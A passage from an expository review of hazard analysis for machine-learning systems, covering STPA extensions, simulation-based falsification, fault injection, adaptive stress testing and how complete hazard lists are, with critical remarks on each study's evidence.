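This step depends heavily on the analysts' skill. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a fixed format for scenarios, similar to the one for unsafe control actions. The format is meant to help beginners who get stuck and to make gaps easier to find.

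The step is even harder when a single network turns images directly into steering and braking commands, because the network may contain no list of objects to inspect. The analysts can record that the network might not command braking, but they can learn little from the control diagram about why.

### What 31 studies left out

Qi, who had led the work on HILLS, the three-level guide-word method, turned to STPA a year later. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) call STPA "arguably more effective" for complex systems of this kind. They searched for publications that applied STPA to robots, autonomous systems or machine learning, and narrowed 144 candidates to 31. Road vehicles were the most common subject, followed by ships and several kinds of robot. All 31 studies produced safety requirements, but only four also produced test cases.

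Qi and colleagues found that only two of the 31 studies analysed the development process as well as the machine in operation, although the cause of a wrong output may lie in the training data or the reward. They also found that every study treated the learned component as a single unit, so none could trace an error to a particular part of the network.

Their extension, DeepSTPA, adds both. It keeps the usual steps but uses a much larger control diagram. One direction of the diagram covers preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, with developers as controllers whose decisions affect the next stage. The other shows the network's layers as steps that pass data to each other.

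They tried it on emergency braking that uses a deep Q-network, a network that learns by reinforcement. For each possible action, the network estimates a Q-value, the total future reward it can expect, and the software then chooses the action with the highest estimate. Ordinary STPA readily finds the unsafe control action "the component does not provide the correct action signal". DeepSTPA adds entries such as these:

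- A developer designs an incomplete reward, for example by forgetting a secondary goal.
- A developer chooses a wrong training setting.
- A layer that extracts features from the image looks at too large a window, or moves the window too far at each step, and loses information.
- The estimated Q-values differ from the true ones.

To see why the last entry matters, suppose the true values are 5 for braking and 1 for driving on. If the network estimates 4.0 for braking and 4.2 for driving on, the machine drives on. Errors in the estimates are harmless as long as the right action still has the highest estimate, so the average error is a poor measure of danger.

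The method is more convincing for the reward than for the entries inside the network. A developer controls training by choosing the reward, and a reward without a penalty for hard braking could produce a car that brakes violently at every shadow. A large window is a design property, and it does not fit the term "unsafe control action" well because whether it is dangerous does not depend on context. As with the inner level of HILLS, an engineer cannot work out from the window size whether the car will fail to detect a pedestrian.

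The resulting requirements are also very general. Those for incorrect Q-values include more varied training data, a balance between trying new actions and repeating good ones, and extra reward signals. A competent developer would probably do these things anyway, and none sets a minimum accuracy for these values before the car may go on the road.

Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA. Their evidence is a table in which they rate their own method as finding hazards and causes "comprehensively" and STPA as finding them "partially". They correctly explain that a diagram with more control actions gives more unsafe ones. But a longer list is better only if the additional entries matter, and no independent team checked whether they do, nor did anyone compare them with records of real failures. Qi and colleagues also rate DeepSTPA as more time-consuming and more difficult.

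### The same idea on the motorway

*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends STPA in much the same way for a system that drives on motorways and hands control back to the driver when it reaches its limits. It covers five stages, from designing the training scenes to operating on the road, and divides the driving network into perception, navigation, and prediction and planning. Of the 14 unsafe control actions it lists as examples, 11 arise before deployment.

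One is the omission of scenes in which vehicles weave between lanes at motorway junctions. Another concerns testing, where an evaluation program gives overly high scores to emergency manoeuvres. The analysis of a missing takeover request is perhaps the most useful, because it stays close to the control loop. Kou and colleagues trace it to four possible causes:

- The monitor responds too weakly to sudden changes in conditions.
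- The message to the driver arrives late.
- The limit for requesting a takeover is wrong.
- The warning is too hard to notice at high speed.

Each cause needs a different repair, and an accuracy test of the driving network would reveal none of them.

Other entries describe results instead of commands. "Insufficient detection of small obstacles" is listed as an unsafe control action of the training stage, although it is a result of poor training. Such entries mix causes with hazards, which also made the life-cycle lists difficult to use. An entry such as "the developers approve the detector without testing it on small obstacles" would name a decision that someone could change.

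Here, too, the claimed advantage rests on the authors' ratings, and such ratings contradict each other. Kou and colleagues rate the cost of ordinary STPA as high, Qi and colleagues rate it as low compared with DeepSTPA, and Leveson and Thomas call it much less costly than the traditional methods. Kou and colleagues also place STPA in the later phases of development, whereas Leveson and Thomas recommend starting it while the machine is still a concept. Working hours recorded by several teams would be more informative than any of these judgements.

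### Testing a drone that learned by trial and error

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) takes a more experimental approach. A drone trained by reinforcement learning turns sensor readings directly into actions, and analysts cannot check every combination of reading and action. RL-STPA therefore divides the mission into phases instead of using a control diagram. Developers test each phase separately but still train the network on the whole mission, because its behaviour in one phase may depend on another.

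The analysts then add disturbances to the tests, in steps from mild to severe. These can include noisy or delayed sensor data, sluggish motors, wind, fog and moving obstacles. The analysts examine the recorded flights to work out which kind of unsafe control action occurred and under what conditions. They use the results to set operating limits and to change the reward or the training programme, and then repeat the tests.

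The example is a simulated quadcopter that delivers a package in a forest. It has to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and drop the package within 0.5 metres of the target. After 20 million training steps, the developers divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They report results only for obstacle avoidance, in which the drone starts on one side of a tree and has to reach a target on the other.

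They also wrote a penalty for this phase alone:

$$\text{penalty} = -5 \times \frac{d_{\text{min}} - d}{d_{\text{min}}}$$

Here $d$ is the measured distance to the obstacle and $d_{\text{min}}$ is the smallest permitted distance. With a minimum of 0.25 metres, a drone 0.1 metres from a trunk scores −3, and one that touches it scores −5. This measure distinguishes a wide pass from a very close one, which a count of collisions does not.

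"Avoid the obstacle" is the analysts' name for a stretch of flight, since the network never issues it as a command. They still define one unsafe version for each of the four types of unsafe command: no avoidance near an obstacle, avoidance when nothing is there, avoidance that starts too late, and avoidance that is too weak. They attribute most failures to avoidance of the wrong strength, which they class as "stopped too soon, applied too long". Leveson and Thomas would class a command that is too weak or too strong under "given". The distinction affects the repair, because a drone that turns too gently needs different training from one that stops turning too early.

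Wind reduced the success rate sharply. Senczyszyn and colleagues state that they flew 20 runs in calm air and 20 at 9 m/s. They give no number for the other wind speeds, but all the rates are multiples of 5%, which fits 20 runs. On that assumption, the usual 95% confidence intervals are wide:

| Wind | Success rate | Successes out of 20 | Range compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20 | 83–100% |
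| 2.25 m/s | 100% | 20 | 83–100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% | 19 | 75–100% |
| 9 m/s | 55% | 11 | 32–77% |
| 18 m/s | 40% | 8 | 19–64% |

The drop between 4.5 and 9 m/s is almost certainly real, as chance alone would produce a drop this large less than 1% of the time. The difference between 9 and 18 m/s could easily be due to chance.

### Is the drone safe up to 4.5 m/s?

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with obstacles that do not vary in size and wind of up to 4.5 m/s. The numbers do not support this. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of at least 19 successes in 20 runs is

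$$p^{20} + 20\,p^{19}(1-p)$$

For $p$ = 0.75 this is 2.4%, just below the 2.5% cutoff for the lower end of the 95% interval. So the result is compatible with a drone that fails at almost one tree in four. To show a success rate of at least 99% at 95% confidence, the developers would need about 300 runs without a failure, which should be feasible in a simulator.

Even a true success rate of 95% would be poor for this mission. If a delivery takes the drone past ten trees and the outcomes are independent, its chance of passing all ten safely is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. The tests also didn't cover winds between 4.5 and 9 m/s, so nobody knows whether performance falls gradually or collapses just above the 4.5 m/s limit. That limit is only a gentle breeze, and gusts could easily exceed it.

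The most serious objection is that, by the paper's own standard, the drone was already hazardous under the easiest conditions. The first hazard listed in the first step of the analysis is "Drone violates minimum separation from obstacles". The drone did this in calm air in front of a single tree, but its success rate in that test was still 100% because runs counted as successes when it reached the other side. In front of a group of three trees, also without wind, it came too close several times and its success rate fell to 90%.

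These objections concern the conclusion more than the method. Testing by phase revealed that the drone was vulnerable to wind and tended to fly too close, both of which an overall mission success rate might have hidden. In response, Senczyszyn and colleagues planned 3 million more training steps at each wind level and changed the reward to penalise close passes, but they do not report how the retrained drone performed. The loop from analysis back into training is the most original part of RL-STPA, and so far there is no evidence that it makes a drone safer. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss rare cases and that a simulation may not contain every danger of a real flight.

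RL-STPA also loses some of STPA's usefulness by omitting the control diagram. The analysis leaves out the operator, who might send the drone out in strong wind, and the weather report, which might be an hour old. A wind limit of 4.5 m/s protects people only if someone measures the wind and has the authority to cancel the flight, and an analyst using ordinary STPA would check both conditions.

### A neural controller with a backup

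*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) keeps the full diagram and analyses a planned flight test in which a neural network steers an aircraft into formation behind one flown by a person. A backup program checks each command from the network and, if it would bring the two aircraft too close together or lead out of the permitted airspace, replaces it with the nearest safe command. A separate monitor checks limits such as speed and angle, and a safety pilot on board can take over at any time.

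They applied the four types to the network, the backup, the monitor and the pilot alike. A few entries, slightly reworded, show the range:

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Sends a command that brings the aircraft too close together | Training did not consider the safety limits | Penalise violations during training, or train with the backup switched on |
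| Network | Sends a command too early or too late | Network is out of step with the aircraft | Use a common clock |
| Backup | Sends an unsafe command | It gives speed in feet per second, but the next unit expects knots | Use the agreed units and format |
| Backup | Sends no command when one is necessary | No safe command exists any more | Alert the pilot |
| Pilot | Takes over too late | Pilot is distracted or has lost sight of the other aircraft | End the test |

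The mix-up of units can cause an accident without a broken part, and both programs could pass their own tests. If the backup sends a command for 300 feet per second and the next component reads it as 300 knots, the aircraft receives a command for 1.7 times the intended speed.

The analysis also led Hobbs and colleagues to change the design. They found that the people on board needed more feedback, including the status of the network and a warning when no signal arrives from the backup. They also added a check that the aircraft starts far enough from its neighbour and from the edge of the permitted airspace, because a backup that is switched on too late may have no safe command left.

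Only the first row of the table depends on the controller being a neural network. The other rows would apply just as well to a hand-written program. Qi and colleagues found this limitation in the survey: the method reveals a great deal about the surroundings of the learned component but little about why the component itself would go wrong. This may not matter much for this machine, because the backup is meant to contain errors whatever their cause.

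The backup, however, relies on the same position reports as the network. The aircraft also sends these reports to the monitor and the pilot's instruments, so one wrong position could cause errors in all four. Hobbs and colleagues noticed this and require the safety pilot to compare the instruments with the view from the window. Many of their other requirements also rely on the pilot taking over. The flight test is a step towards aircraft with nobody on board, and for those the analysts would have to replace each of these requirements.

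The flight test was hypothetical when they wrote, and they describe the requirements as early-stage. Several of them only call for a "contingency plan", which they admit is itself difficult to write.

### Hundreds of requirements

Analysts also use STPA for other machines. For example, *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* applies it to a medical robot, in addition to guide words. As the control diagrams grow, the large number of results becomes a problem.

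*A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues, 2025) reports that analysing a complex system such as automated road traffic can produce up to a few thousand requirements. The team studied the operation of electric air taxis with the UK Civil Aviation Authority. A companion paper, *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), had sorted the unsafe control actions into five priority classes. The team derived 432 requirements from the top two classes alone, then merged duplicates to reduce them to 202.

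To rank these requirements, experts scored each one on four criteria. The type of remedy had a weight of 0.4, with the highest score for a design change that eliminates the cause and the lowest for training and warning signs. Whether regulations already covered the problem had a weight of 0.3, and time and cost had 0.15 each. The team then combined the weighted score with the priority of the unsafe control action. It also varied the experts' scores by 10% in repeated simulations to test how stable the ranking was. Some requirements hardly moved, but others shifted by more than five places.

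The ranking makes the list usable, and the work contributed to an official publication on air-taxi risks. However, the ranking relies on expert guesses, which STPA avoids in its earlier steps. The simulation shows how sensitive the order is to small changes in the scores, but it cannot correct a score that all the experts got wrong. This is a particular danger with a learned component. Experts may place an unsafe command in the third class only because they have never seen the component make that mistake, and analysts do not search for the causes of commands in that class at this stage.

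## How are the situations that trigger unsafe behaviour found?

Analysts can easily list an unsafe behaviour, such as "the car does not brake for a pedestrian", but they are much less likely to think of a specific trigger, such as the reflective strips in the insurance institute's tests. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) argues that fault trees and HAZOP cannot cover every way a hazard arises, because the parts of such a machine interact in complex ways and its learned components are opaque.

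Engineers therefore use simulation as a second source, but they cannot simulate every combination of conditions. Five properties, such as clothing, lighting, speed, starting position and road surface, with ten values each give 100,000 combinations. One computer would need almost a year to run them all at five minutes per run, the average in the experiments by Sharifi and colleagues. The wind tests on the delivery drone avoided this problem by trying only a few fixed wind speeds. Search-based testing instead uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one.

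### Scoring how close a run came to breaking a rule

Engineers first write the safety rule as a formula that a program can check over a whole run. A common language for this is signal temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary comparisons. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, give the example of a car that must always stay more than 5 metres from an obstacle:

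$$G_{[0,T]}\,\big(d(t) > 5\big)$$

Here $G$ means "always", $T$ is the end of the run and $d(t)$ is the distance at time $t$. After each simulated run, a program calculates the smallest margin by which the car kept the rule, known as the robustness:

$$\text{score} = \min_{t}\,\big(d(t) - 5\big)$$

A negative score means that the car broke the rule. Suppose the car from the earlier examples is travelling at 20 m/s, needs 33.3 metres to stop, and approaches a person standing 45 metres ahead. The conditions affect only how late the detector recognises the person (the delays are invented):

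| Run | Conditions | Delay | Closest distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bright street, light clothing | 0.1 s | 9.7 m | 4.7 |
| 2 | Dim street, light clothing | 0.3 s | 5.7 m | 0.7 |
| 3 | Dim street, dark clothing | 0.5 s | 1.7 m | −3.3 |

A pass-or-fail result would be the same for the first two runs, but the score shows that dimming the light reduced the margin by 4 metres, so the optimiser keeps the street dim and changes something else. It continues until it finds a negative score or runs out of time. Researchers call this search falsification. If it finds no negative score, the rule may still be false, and estimating how many failures remain is a separate statistical problem.

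### Which recognition errors endanger the car?

The search becomes much harder when the input includes camera images. A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, and most changes to them produce meaningless noise. Dreossi and colleagues reduced the problem by analysing the car and its image classifier separately before combining the results.

One study simulated emergency braking at speeds of up to 40 mph, with a stationary car up to 60 metres ahead. It ran the model once with a perfect classifier and once with one that was always wrong. The classifier's answer matters in conditions where the car avoids a collision with the perfect classifier but not with the wrong one, and the study calls these conditions the region of uncertainty. Radar handled everything within 30 metres, so the region contained only longer distances.

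Next, they tested real classifiers on 1,000 artificial pictures of a car on a desert road, varying its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. They then put misclassified pictures back into the full simulation. The rule here was simply "no collision", so the score is the smallest distance in metres:

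| Speed | Starting distance | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 | Collision |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 | Collision |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 | Collision |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.40 | No collision |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 | No collision |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 | No collision |

Testing the classifier alone could not have shown that the same type of recognition error was harmless in half of these cases. At 25 mph, starting 5 metres farther away changed the score by more than 32 metres. Nearby scores give little indication of such a jump, so an optimiser that follows gradual improvements may search on the wrong side of it.

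In a second simulation, a small network had to detect cows on the road. It classified 95% of its validation images correctly, but when Dreossi and colleagues simulated the misclassified images that the analysis found, most led to a collision.

Results of this kind apply to only one classifier, so developers would have to repeat the analysis after retraining. Sharifi and colleagues avoid this by searching outputs that a detector might produce, without using a real detector. They aim to find the hazard boundary, which separates safe combinations of situation and output from unsafe ones. A monitor in the car could then block dangerous outputs from any future version of the detector.

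One study tested the open-source driving software Pylot in the simulator CARLA and required the car to stay at least 1.5 metres from the vehicle in front. Each candidate situation combines seven properties of the scene, such as weather and road shape, with up to two detected objects that have 11 properties each, so the search has 29 dimensions. The method keeps one population of scenes and another of detector outputs. It tests scenes and outputs in pairs, keeps the most useful members of each population, then recombines them and adds random changes.

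CARLA moves pedestrians at random, so similar inputs can have different results and the boundary is not sharp. Sharifi and colleagues therefore call a region unsafe if more than 10% of the combinations in it break the rule, and search for points where the share is close to 10%. With 1,300 simulations per search, their method found an average of 57.5 clearly different points near the boundary at a medium level of precision, compared with 18.8 for an ordinary evolutionary search and 0.5 for random search. When points had to be much closer to the boundary, the ordinary evolutionary search found a few and their method found none, so their method maps the boundary broadly but coarsely. The experiments took more than 1,800 hours of computing.

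The simplified outputs also leave out an important type of error, in which the detector repeatedly loses or reclassifies a pedestrian, as happened before the fatal Uber crash in Tempe. The search cannot represent this because each object keeps one label and moves in a straight line across the image, and there are never more than two objects.

### Breaking a sensor on purpose

Engineers can also search for the most dangerous way a part could fail. In fault injection, they introduce an error into a simulated or real machine and observe what happens. In *Machine Learning-based Fault Injection for Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, Oakes, Moradi and colleagues did this with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed but slows down for a vehicle ahead. In their scenario, another car pulls into the lane to overtake while the speed sensor is stuck at a false value.

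Software trained by reinforcement learning set when the sensor stuck and what value it reported. The reward was higher when the car was faster, the gap smaller and the crash earlier. The worst cases were then replayed in CARLA and graded using rules that took time into account. For example, a case received the second-highest severity grade if the collision force stayed at 40 g or more for 0.1 seconds. The program combined the severity with how hard the situation was to control and how common it was, and suggested an integrity level, which determines how demanding the safety measures must be.

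| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Inserting the fault into the model | 2.7 minutes |
| Searching for dangerous times and values | 13.5 minutes |
| Simulating and displaying one case | 2.5 minutes |
| Suggesting the integrity level | 3 seconds |

An analysis takes about twenty minutes, and a new visualisation takes less than three. Oakes and colleagues imagine engineers running such simulations while they discuss a hazard. They do not want to replace the engineers, because the simulation may not be accurate enough and somebody has to take legal responsibility.

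The suggested grades are less informative than the pictures. With the fault, the grade was D, the highest, on a dry road, in rain and on a rainy night, so the grades did not show which situation was worst. The grade also does not account for how often the sensor sticks. Oakes and colleagues set exposure to the highest level by hand because the driving situations are common, even if the fault is rare.

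They had also chosen the faulty sensor in advance, so the search could not reveal a weak point in any other part. The cruise control was conventional software. To apply the method to a learned component, engineers could replace the stuck sensor with a typical recognition error, such as a detector losing the car ahead for half a second.

Other teams report large gains over random testing. *DELFASE* (2022), which trains a generative network to propose faults, reached a fault coverage of up to 89% on adaptive cruise control, compared with around 10% for random sampling. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* presents DriveFI, which found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours when applied to driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu. Many of these faults could affect the brakes through the same route, so fixing them may take fewer than 561 repairs.

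### Looking for the likeliest failure

The worst crash a search can find may depend on coincidences that will never happen on a real road. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first used on aircraft collision avoidance, looks for the most probable failure instead. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) puts the problem this way:

$$\text{maximise } P(s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_t \in E$$

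Here $s$ is the state of the simulation at each step, $a$ is what the search makes the surroundings do, and $E$ is the set of failures, such as collisions.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the idea to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph. The search controls how the pedestrians accelerate and how much noise the car's sensors receive, and is rewarded as follows:

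$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if there is a collision} \\ -10{,}000 - 1{,}000 \times \text{distance} & \text{if time runs out} \\ -\log(1+M) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

The distance is the gap between the car and the nearest pedestrian. $M$ measures how far the pedestrians' movements and the sensor noise are from their expected values in the model, roughly in standard deviations. The large penalty pushes the search towards a collision, and the small penalties then favour collisions that need little unusual behaviour.

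However, the small penalty is a poor substitute for probability. Ten steps with $M$ = 2 receive a total penalty of about 11 points, while a single step with $M$ = 20 receives only 3. Yet the single step is far less probable than the ten smaller ones together under the bell curve that Koren and colleagues assume for the pedestrians' movements. The search could therefore return a pedestrian who makes one wildly improbable movement and overlook a more plausible path to the same collision.

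Even a correct formula would find only what is likely according to the model. The model assumes that pedestrians on average hold their course regardless of the car. It has no variable for clothing, so its results could never include reflective strips.

In two of the three scenarios, the pedestrian turned towards the car, so the designers had nothing to repair. In the third, the driving software ignored a person approaching the crossing until they had stepped onto the road. Koren and colleagues recommended having the car monitor the area beyond the kerb.

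### Twenty-five versions of one failure

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, examined how often such unhelpful results occur. They simulated two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing and asked the search for 25 failures. All 25 were of the same type, in which the first car had stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then moved too close to it. They repeated the search with an extra reward for paths that differed from those already found:

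| Type of failure | Original reward | Reward for different failures |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian gets too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car does not brake enough for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

The change uncovered two types of failure that engineers could address, although the pedestrian still caused most of the failures found. In a separate experiment with one car and one pedestrian, Corso and colleagues addressed blame directly by counting a collision only if the car had broken a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which calculates a minimum safe distance from speed, response time and braking. In most of the collisions found this way, the car had behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian directly in front of it.

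Rules for assigning blame depend on assumptions. Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero because the simulated car reacted without delay, and they warn that such values affect which failures the search finds. A strict rule could also discard useful cases. If a car hits a child who runs into the road near a school, and it could have stopped in time by slowing down earlier, engineers would want to know about it even if the car had the right of way.

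### Generated traffic

Recent work uses generative models to create more realistic traffic. A diffusion model trained on recordings turns random noise step by step into plausible paths for all the vehicles in a scene. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) used such a model to steer selected vehicles into aggressive cut-ins and sudden braking, which exposed failures of driving software that standard benchmarks had not revealed. The many small steps take time and their errors accumulate, so *RiskFlow* (2026) generates a scene in a single step.

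A crash generated for testing is useful only if a competent driver could have avoided it. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, build this condition into their method. A language model turns a description such as "a car cuts in at a short gap" into a temporal-logic formula, and a program checks the formula for errors. Another program then changes an existing scene as little as possible to satisfy the formula.

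Zeng and colleagues first plan the attack against a car that does not react. They then keep the attack fixed and calculate a response that begins once the attack is visible. If the program optimised both cars together, it could protect the tested car by moving the attacker away, so that nothing dangerous happened, or it could let the attacker follow the tested car's evasive manoeuvre until a crash was inevitable. In one cut-in, braking at 2.8 m/s², less than half the deceleration in the braking example above, was enough to avoid a crash, so driving software that crashes there has failed to handle a quite manageable situation.

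The method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that the public data could represent. Learned planners failed more often in the generated scenes than in the original ones, and further training on the generated scenes lowered one planner's failure rate in critical situations. The size of the improvement depended on the time gap that the formula required the car to keep, so the engineers who write the formula still decide what counts as good driving.

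These scenes consist of paths on a map, without camera images, so they can expose a planner that responds badly to a cut-in, but not a detector that fails to recognise a motorcyclist at dusk.

### When the simulator is also a learned model

To search for recognition failures, engineers need realistic images, which are expensive to build by hand. Learned simulators, also called world models, are trained on video and generate these images. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, has shown scenes from its simulator that include a lion, a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex and a truck blocking the road facing the wrong way. It wants to use the simulator to explore "situations never directly observed by our fleet", as The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* reports. Such scenes are very useful for imagining triggering conditions, but because the fleet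 has never observed these situations, Waymo has no recordings of its own to check the scenes against.

Robots are easier to check because engineers can rebuild a scene on a table. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a team at Google DeepMind fine-tuned a video model on robot recordings to predict what four cameras would see after each movement of a two-armed robot. The team compared the model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of the robot's control software.

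The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. The team also changed the scenes by adding coloured cloths, soft toys or unfamiliar objects. For the best version, the simulator correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would cause the most failures, and the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. The versions were harder to rank on unfamiliar objects because all of them did badly. An engineer could use such a simulator to choose between two controllers or to find a weak point, but should not use its failure rate in a risk calculation.

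The team then searched for unsafe behaviour by generating scenes that contained something dangerous, such as a knife, and giving the robot an ambiguous instruction that it could carry out safely only by taking the scene into account. Some of the unsafe movements also occurred when the team recreated the scenes with real objects. This is probably the best use of a learned simulator for hazard identification, because the simulator produces candidate cases with little effort and real tests confirm them. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, likewise describes agreement with real robots as the criterion for a simulated evaluation. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) points out that a world model's success in other roles, such as generating training data, does not show that it can be used to evaluate robots reliably.

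*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) names simulator exploitation as the central risk, in which software trained in a learned simulator can take advantage of the simulator's errors. A search for failures has the same problem, because an optimiser that seeks the lowest score will tend to find cases where the simulator is wrong, such as a pedestrian vanishing between two images. Sharifi and colleagues call the violations they found "real" whether or not engineers can interpret them, but these violations have been shown only in the CARLA simulator.

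False failures waste time, but engineers can identify them by repeating the cases on a test track. Simulators that make the task too easy are more dangerous, because the search finds no failures and nobody has a reason to look further. Engineers can reduce this risk by also recreating some passed cases in reality, especially those with scores just above zero.

### From a failing run to a mechanism

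A failing run is an example of a hazard, but engineers still have to find its cause before they can repair the machine. This was easy for Koren and colleagues because people had written the driving rules by hand, and anyone could read in them that the car ignored pedestrians outside the road. Sharifi and colleagues found it "extremely difficult" to explain why an output is dangerous in one scene and not in another, because the danger depends on how the rest of the software uses the output.

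The most practical approach is to change one thing at a time. In the run by Dreossi and colleagues that began at 27 mph and 45 metres, moving the other car from the middle of the road to the side changed the score from −23.86 to 9.09. The speed, starting distance and brightness were the same, so the car's position in the picture must have caused the change. Videos of simulated runs can also help. In one that the Google DeepMind team generated, the robot was supposed to put a pink brush in a bowl but moved towards a banana. In many of the other simulated failures with unfamiliar objects, the robot also went for a more familiar object. This points to a problem in how the software follows instructions, which a better gripper would not solve.

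Such comparisons locate the error but do not fully explain it. Dreossi and colleagues suspect that AlexNet had seen too few training pictures of cars in the middle of the road. They could have tested this by adding such pictures, retraining the classifier and repeating the failed runs, but they left identifying gaps in training data to later work.

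## How complete are hazard lists, and can language models improve them?

A team can keep adding hazards to its list from guide words, control diagrams and failed simulations, but eventually it has to stop and build the machine. It would then like to know how many hazards the list is missing, which depends on what the list is supposed to cover.

A list can be complete in form, with an entry for every command under each of STPA's four types of unsafe control action, and still omit a context such as the reflective strips. It also omits any command that nobody drew in the control diagram. Most experiments measure a different kind of completeness by comparing the list with another, such as one that experts wrote for the same machine.

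Safety depends on whether the hazard list contains everything that will go wrong. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that nobody can verify this before the machine is in use, because some failures become known only through accidents, often years after the design decisions behind them. Companies also tend to keep their incident records private, so a team can seldom check its list against other companies' failures.

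### Comparing methods on the same machine

*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2021) compares four methods of hazard analysis for automatic emergency braking. FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method, examines how ordinary variations in several functions can combine into an accident. The comparison uses a framework from research on why people accept and use new technology, so it can help a company choose a method that its engineers will use, but it cannot show which method misses the most hazards.

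*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* analyses a two-armed robot that supports patients with reduced upper-body strength during breast X-rays. It applies the guide words of SHARD to technical and procedural deviations, and STPA to the interaction between people and the robot. Many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions or a misunderstanding of what the robot was doing, and involved no broken component. Because each method covered a different part of the work, the results do not show what either would have missed alone.

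Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, provide counts. One of them had already used STPA to analyse a forward collision avoidance system, a form of automatic emergency braking. A second researcher then analysed the same system with FMEA, using the same documents but without looking at the earlier results. The two analyses took about the same time.

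| Found by | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Both | 13 |
| STPA only | 9 |
| FMEA only | 8 |
| Total | 30 |

Each analyst therefore missed more than a quarter of the combined list. For example, the FMEA table includes an attacker who impersonates a measuring device, but the STPA list does not. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the methods give similar results, and they point out that earlier comparisons, which had favoured STPA, were carried out by people involved in developing it. Their own comparison used a different analyst for each method, so the differences may have more to do with the analysts than with the methods.

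The overlap also allows a rough estimate of what both analysts missed. The STPA analyst found 13 of the 21 hazards on the FMEA list, or 62%. If this analyst also found 62% of all hazards, the 22 on the STPA list imply a total of

$$\frac{22}{13/21} \approx 36$$

so about six hazards would be on neither list. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that the analysts worked independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. In practice, obvious hazards tend to end up on both lists and obscure ones on neither, so the estimate is probably too low.

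Both lists give faulty sensors, software defects and communication errors as the causes of a wrong or missing signal from the object detection. They omit the case where the detector works as designed but still fails to recognise a person, which is the main worry with a learned component.

### Would two teams agree?

A hazard analysis is repeatable if different analysts get the same results when they apply the same method to the same system. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes a test in which several analysts work independently and their lists are compared. The paper leaves the test to others but identifies a likely source of disagreement. Analysts draw the control diagram from their own perspective, and the rest of the analysis depends on it. Fixed steps for drawing it might make the results more alike. Siddique expects five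 experienced engineers to produce five different fault trees for the same system and considers this legitimate, but gives no measurement.

The available figures on agreement come from reviewing existing hazard assessments, which is easier than writing new ones. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, assembled 3,000 assessments from the car industry. Two safety engineers, who had first calibrated together on definitions and difficult cases, reviewed each one independently and agreed on about 90% of the entries. Two teams that each wrote an assessment from scratch would probably agree much less.

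Any figure for agreement also depends on the rule for matching entries. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool in which several language models carry out STPA and a program compares their results. The original comparison reported 100% disagreement when the models had only given the same controllers different names. The team then matched entries by counting shared words. Matching by meaning, with another learned model, gave match rates 43 to 61 percentage points higher for losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and safety constraints. A comparison of two human teams would have the same problem, and its percentage would mean little without the matching rule.

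### Two estimates of what has not happened yet

Once a machine is running, engineers can use its record to estimate what they have not yet seen. Suppose an event has probability $p$ in each trial. The chance that it never occurs in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

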